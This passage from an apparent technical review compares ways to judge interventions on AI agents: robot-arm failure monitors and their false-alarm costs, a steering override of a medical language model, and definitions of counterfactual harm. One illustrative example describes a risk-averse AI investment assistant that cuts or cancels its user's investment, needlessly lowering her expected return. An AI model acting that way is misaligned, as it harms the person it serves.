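which is the condition for a positive net effect. In a trial on ALFWorld, interventions rescued about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failures and ruined about 56% of its few successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the criterion favoured intervening, and the full test bore this out.

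Within a single trial, however, the criterion adds nothing to a plain comparison of success rates, because it holds exactly when rescued runs outnumber ruined ones. Knowing r and d separately helps predict the effect on an agent with a different failure rate, but only if r and d stay the same. Vasudev and colleagues think estimates from one kind of task are unlikely to carry over to another. A high failure rate also doesn't ensure that intervening will help. Qwen-3-8B failed 90% of the time when it had to repair software in a single attempt, but the interventions changed its success rate by 0 and −2.2 points because it had no later steps in which to recover.

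Chance also affects the separate rates. If choosing the better of two runs raises Qwen-3-8B's success from 57% to 68%, about 22 tasks in 100 must fail on one run and succeed on the other without any critic. Comparing those two runs would appear to show about 11 rescues and 11 disruptions. In one matched set of 100 HotpotQA tasks, the critic's interventions produced 7 rescues and 11 disruptions. Chance adds about equally to both counts, so it largely cancels out of the net effect, but it can greatly inflate r and d. Running the agent twice without the critic would measure this inflation.

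Some of the published counts are also hard to reconcile. Vasudev and colleagues say that MiniMax-M2.1 lost 7.3 tasks for each one rescued, which fits the 26-point fall in its success rate on HotpotQA. But their pooled table for HotpotQA and GAIA lists 61 rescues and 62 disruptions for that model, which would have barely changed its success rate. The success rates are better evidence than the pooled counts.

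### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Branching experiments with household agents had already shown that predicted failure poorly indicates whether intervening will help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this for robot arms and also accounted for the burden of each intervention. Its original agents were OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The main test was LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with disturbances such as sensor noise.

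The researchers recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the network every 8 or 10 steps. They then ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 of the saved states. In some branches the network continued. In others, a fixed script froze the arm, sometimes lowered it and opened the gripper, then pulled it back and returned control to the network. Branches from the same state could end differently because the network's arm movements had small random errors.

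They called a state recoverable if at least one available action gave a 50% chance or better of finishing the task in the time left:

max over actions a of P(success | state, a) ≥ 0.5

A deliberately low estimate of each probability reduced the influence of a few lucky branches. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed runs on LIBERO-Plus, only 14 passed through a recoverable state if the network had to continue by itself, compared with 34 if the script was also available. The script also extended the time for a rescue. In the median run with a recoverable state, the last such state came at step 44 of 220 with the network alone and at step 64 when either the network or the script could continue.

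The same script did less for other agents. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures had a recoverable state whether the network continued or the script stepped in. The researchers also made two weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT by adding errors to its movements. Replacing continuation with the script reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 out of 51 for one version, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 for the other. The rescue rate therefore depends on how well the override suits the agent.

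### The price of a false alarm

A simpler response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. Since a failed attempt needs a reset anyway, a correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have wasted before giving up. A false alarm costs a reset and a whole new attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the two equal to find the highest affordable false-alarm rate. In slightly different notation, with one reset as the unit of cost, it is

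f* = p/(1 − p) × qc(T_fail − t_alarm) / (1 + C − c(T_success − t_false))

Here p is the failure rate, q is the share of failures that set off the alarm, c is the cost of one step, and C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start with no monitor. T_fail − t_alarm is the number of steps a correct alarm saves, and T_success − t_false is the number of steps left when a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded.

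One monitor raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while. The evaluation counts the median successful attempt as equivalent to a tenth of a reset. In 1,000 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, about 137 fail. The monitor catches 121 of those and saves 87 steps each time, equivalent to about 11 resets in total. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of 1.24 resets, so the monitor breaks even at about 9 false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, a rate of 1.01%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, which added the equivalent of 78 resets. Overall, the monitor added the equivalent of 0.084 resets per completed task, with a 95% interval of 0.029 to 0.139.

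Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate no higher than about 2.8–3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% for π0.5. The researchers set the real monitor's threshold to give a 5% rate on validation data, which would have been too high even if the rate had stayed at 5% on new runs.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five of the usual measures of a monitor's quality, covering detection and timing, to 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The results favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 cases, though the cases overlap and so aren't 75 independent tests. But acting on the alarms did not clearly cost less than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations.

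Part of the discrepancy comes from the length of the runs. All 262 failed runs lasted until the 220-step limit, so counting steps alone separates them perfectly from successful runs. Comparing a monitor with random alarms is also too easy a test. Monitors passed it in 5 of the 15 combinations, but a monitor with deliberately reversed scores passed it on all four test sets.

Intervention helped in some tests of the weakened networks, which failed more often. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity reduced resets per completed task in three of six evaluations of these networks. The largest reduction was 0.043, on a set where 34% of attempts failed. Sending alarms to the recovery script instead of resetting cut the overhead from false alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but even then no monitor was clearly better than none on LIBERO-Plus.

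These results come from simulations in which failed robots ran out of time but did no damage. If failures also did damage and the alarms came early enough to prevent it, the formula implies that the stalled-arm monitor would break even at damage worth about 0.6 resets per failure. The damage from a robot that might drop a battery could easily exceed that. The recovery script was also crude, and the researchers make no claim about recovery methods that learn or plan.

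### Repairs and regressions in medical answers

Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SingProbe Technical Report*, give both rates for an override of AntAngelMed, a medical language model. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity as it writes and estimates whether a medical error is developing. If so, a copy of the model that the researchers trained on medical errors scores the candidates for the next word. The system then combines the two sets of scores:

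new score = (1 + α) × model's score − α × error-trained copy's score

This makes the words that the copy favours less likely. The system considers only the original model's 50 top candidates and uses α = 2 until the risk passes. The researchers compared answers to the same prompts with and without the override and sorted them into errors, safe answers and uncertain ones:

| Change caused by the override | All answers that started in that group | Only those where the override acted |
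| --- | --- | --- |
| Error to safe | 12.58% | 15.22% |
| Error to safe or uncertain | 25.03% | 30.27% |
| Safe to error or uncertain | 1.84% | 6.78% |

The override turned about half of the errors it removed into uncertain answers instead of safe ones. It acted on about 83% of the answers that would have been wrong and 27% of those that would have been safe (the first column divided by the second).

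A repair rate of 12.58% against a regression rate of 1.84% looks like an easy win, but the percentages refer to different groups of answers. If we leave aside answers that were uncertain to begin with, the override increases the number of safe answers only when errors make up more than

0.0184 / (0.1258 + 0.0184) = 12.8%

of the total. If 5% of answers were wrong, the same rates would mean about 0.6 repairs and 1.7 regressions per 100 answers. Even then, the override might be worth having if most regressions are to uncertain answers, which probably do less harm than errors. Cui and colleagues don't separate the two.

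The regression rate may also be lower in ordinary use. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the override acted on 4.69% of examples, and the model's score rose from 88.8 to 90.1. The override never acted on a set of competition maths problems, where the score stayed at 66.7. When the researchers left the override on permanently, the maths score fell to 60.0.

Another version acts more strongly but for at most 64 tokens. It kept 93% of the full version's repairs and needed much less computing time than running both copies throughout. But regressions rose from 1.84% to 2.53%, which raises the break-even error rate to 17.8%.

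### Verdicts without an exact price

All of these verdicts depend on someone's idea of a good outcome. Vasudev and colleagues count correct answers, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assign a value to a robot's time, and Cui and colleagues decide what counts as a medical error. An evaluator who needs the designer's intention to judge an override has measured nothing about the intention itself, but can often reach a verdict with much less than an exact statement of what the designer wants.

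Suppose nobody knows what the vase is worth. Here are the values of the four runs at three plausible prices:

| Cost of a broken vase | Own route | Detour | Diversion | Wide swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | −4 | −14 |
| 60 | −6 | 4 | −4 | −54 |

The detour breaks even when the vase is worth 10 points. It is harmful below that value and useful above it. The diversion is useful only if the vase is worth more than 50 points, because losing the parcel is then better than risking the vase. The wide swing is worse than the robot's own route if the vase has any positive value. The detour always beats the diversion by 8 points.

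One run dominates another if it is at least as good under every valuation on the list and better under at least one. The robot's own route dominates the wide swing, so an evaluator can call the wide swing harmful without deciding how many points the vase is worth. The detour dominates the robot's own route only if the vase is worth at least 10 points under every valuation.

The same approach works for rescues and disruptions. If a ruined run counts k times as much as a rescued one, the net effect is (1 − s)r − ksd. With r = 0.3, d = 0.1 and s = 0.4, this is positive for any k below 4.5, so people can disagree widely about k and still agree that the override helps. At s = 0.8 it is positive only for k below 0.75, so anyone who weights ruined and rescued runs equally should reject the override.

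To check their verdict against the stalled-arm monitor, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a median successful attempt as equivalent to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 resets. The monitor increased the total burden per task each time, by 0.087, 0.084, 0.076 and 0.055 resets. Extending their formula shows that the verdict reverses when an attempt is equivalent to about 1.3 resets. A laboratory where an attempt takes ten minutes and a reset takes two could therefore reasonably use a monitor that a factory with slow resets should reject.

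Dominance is only as convincing as the list of valuations. If the list includes the valuation of someone who hates the vase, the wide swing is no longer dominated. If the list is long enough to satisfy everybody, dominance may give no verdicts. An evaluator could instead average over the list. If penalties of 5 and 20 points are equally likely, the average is 12.5 and the detour comes out slightly ahead. But the evaluator has to defend the probabilities as well as the valuations.

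### Asking people to compare runs

Another way to avoid assigning a value to each outcome is to show people two runs from the same starting point, one with the override and one without, and ask which they prefer. Hiding which run had the override stops them from simply favouring the human operator or the machine.

Counting the judges' votes can still give the wrong answer. The vase survives four times in five on the robot's own route, and judges prefer that route in those runs because the parcel arrives two steps sooner. The detour therefore loses 80% of the comparisons, even though designers who value the vase at 20 points would rate it higher on average. Judges need to say how much better one run is than the other. The average difference is then 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 18 = 2 points in favour of the detour, but this calculation again requires a value for the vase.

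Judges can also assess only what they notice. A video of the robot may not show the vase, and a layperson may prefer a fluent medical answer with the wrong dose. Language models cost less than human raters but may not agree with them. In Ong and colleagues' study of steering, the two disagreed on most of the behaviours checked. The choice of judge matters even when all the judges see everything, because the person waiting for the parcel and the owner of the vase may give different answers.

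### Counterfactual harm

An average improvement can hide the fact that an override makes some people worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise survival to 80%, but only the second kills people who would have recovered without it.

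Their definitions compare the outcome of an action with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, such as no treatment. If U is the person's utility, then

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

benefit = E[max(0, U(action) − U(default))]

The benefit minus the harm equals the change in expected utility. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the benefit is (1 − s)r and the harm is sd. In the medical example, s is 0.5. The first treatment has r = 0.6 and d = 0, which gives a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. The second has r = 0.8 and d = 0.2, which gives a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1.

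If the delivery robot's default is its own route and breaking the vase loses 20 points, the detour has a harm of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, because the parcel usually arrives late for no reason, and a benefit of 0.2 × 18 = 3.6. Richens and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker who especially wants to avoid doing harm should subtract an additional λ times the harm. The detour is then worth 4 − 1.6λ, compared with 2 for the robot's own route, so this decision-maker would reject it if λ were above 1.25. In a model of aripiprazole dosing, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

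Penalising risk is not a substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make an extra trade that adds a guaranteed $10. A sufficiently risk-averse assistant shrinks or cancels the investment to reduce the variation in her returns, and it never makes the extra trade. It treats losses that the market would have caused anyway as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

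Richens and colleagues prove a more general result. Under mild conditions, an agent whose objective depends only on its action and the outcome will choose a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment, even if it can retrain there. They call an action needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and does less harm.

Measuring counterfactual harm is harder than measuring an average effect. A clinical trial can show that the second treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, but that result is consistent with any harm between 0 and 0.2. The figure of 0.1 assumes that the treatment is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it as those who would have died without it. r and d are often easier to measure for a simulated robot than for a person, because only a simulator can run both versions from the same state.

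Counterfactual harm also depends on a valuation, because measuring it requires the utility of the person affected. It requires a default action too, which raises the same difficulty that research on side effects has with baselines.

### Objections to the counterfactual definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group was about to attack it and would have killed everyone there. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees, but a simple comparison of outcomes implies that it didn't, because they would have died either way.

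Their own definition first requires that the action caused the outcome, and this test can hold some other facts as they actually were. The rebels never actually killed the refugees. If that fact is held fixed and the drone doesn't bomb, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. An action is then harmful if it causes the person's utility to fall below a default level. Richens and colleagues reply that the counterfactual account can handle such cases with a more detailed causal analysis. They also say that the rival definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for anything but simple models.

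The default level can be as controversial as the price of the vase. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him. He would have been hurt much more badly if the car had done nothing, but he says he would have swerved around the obstacle without injury if it had alerted him. The car helped Bob compared with doing nothing but, if he is right about his driving, harmed him compared with alerting him.

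Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows exactly what the parties disagree about. If a diagnostic system misses an operable tumour, for instance, the patient's family may compare the result with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital may compare it only with what its system could have achieved. Beckers and colleagues also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls the concept of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved notions.

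Someone who only has to decide whether to keep an override can avoid much of this dispute. Switching the override off restores the original agent's behaviour, so that behaviour is the natural default, and the decision doesn't depend on whether the operator or the robot would have been to blame for the vase. An insurer or a court does need to assign blame, and for them an operator who smashes a vase that the robot was about to smash has still broken it, even though the override left the outcome no worse.
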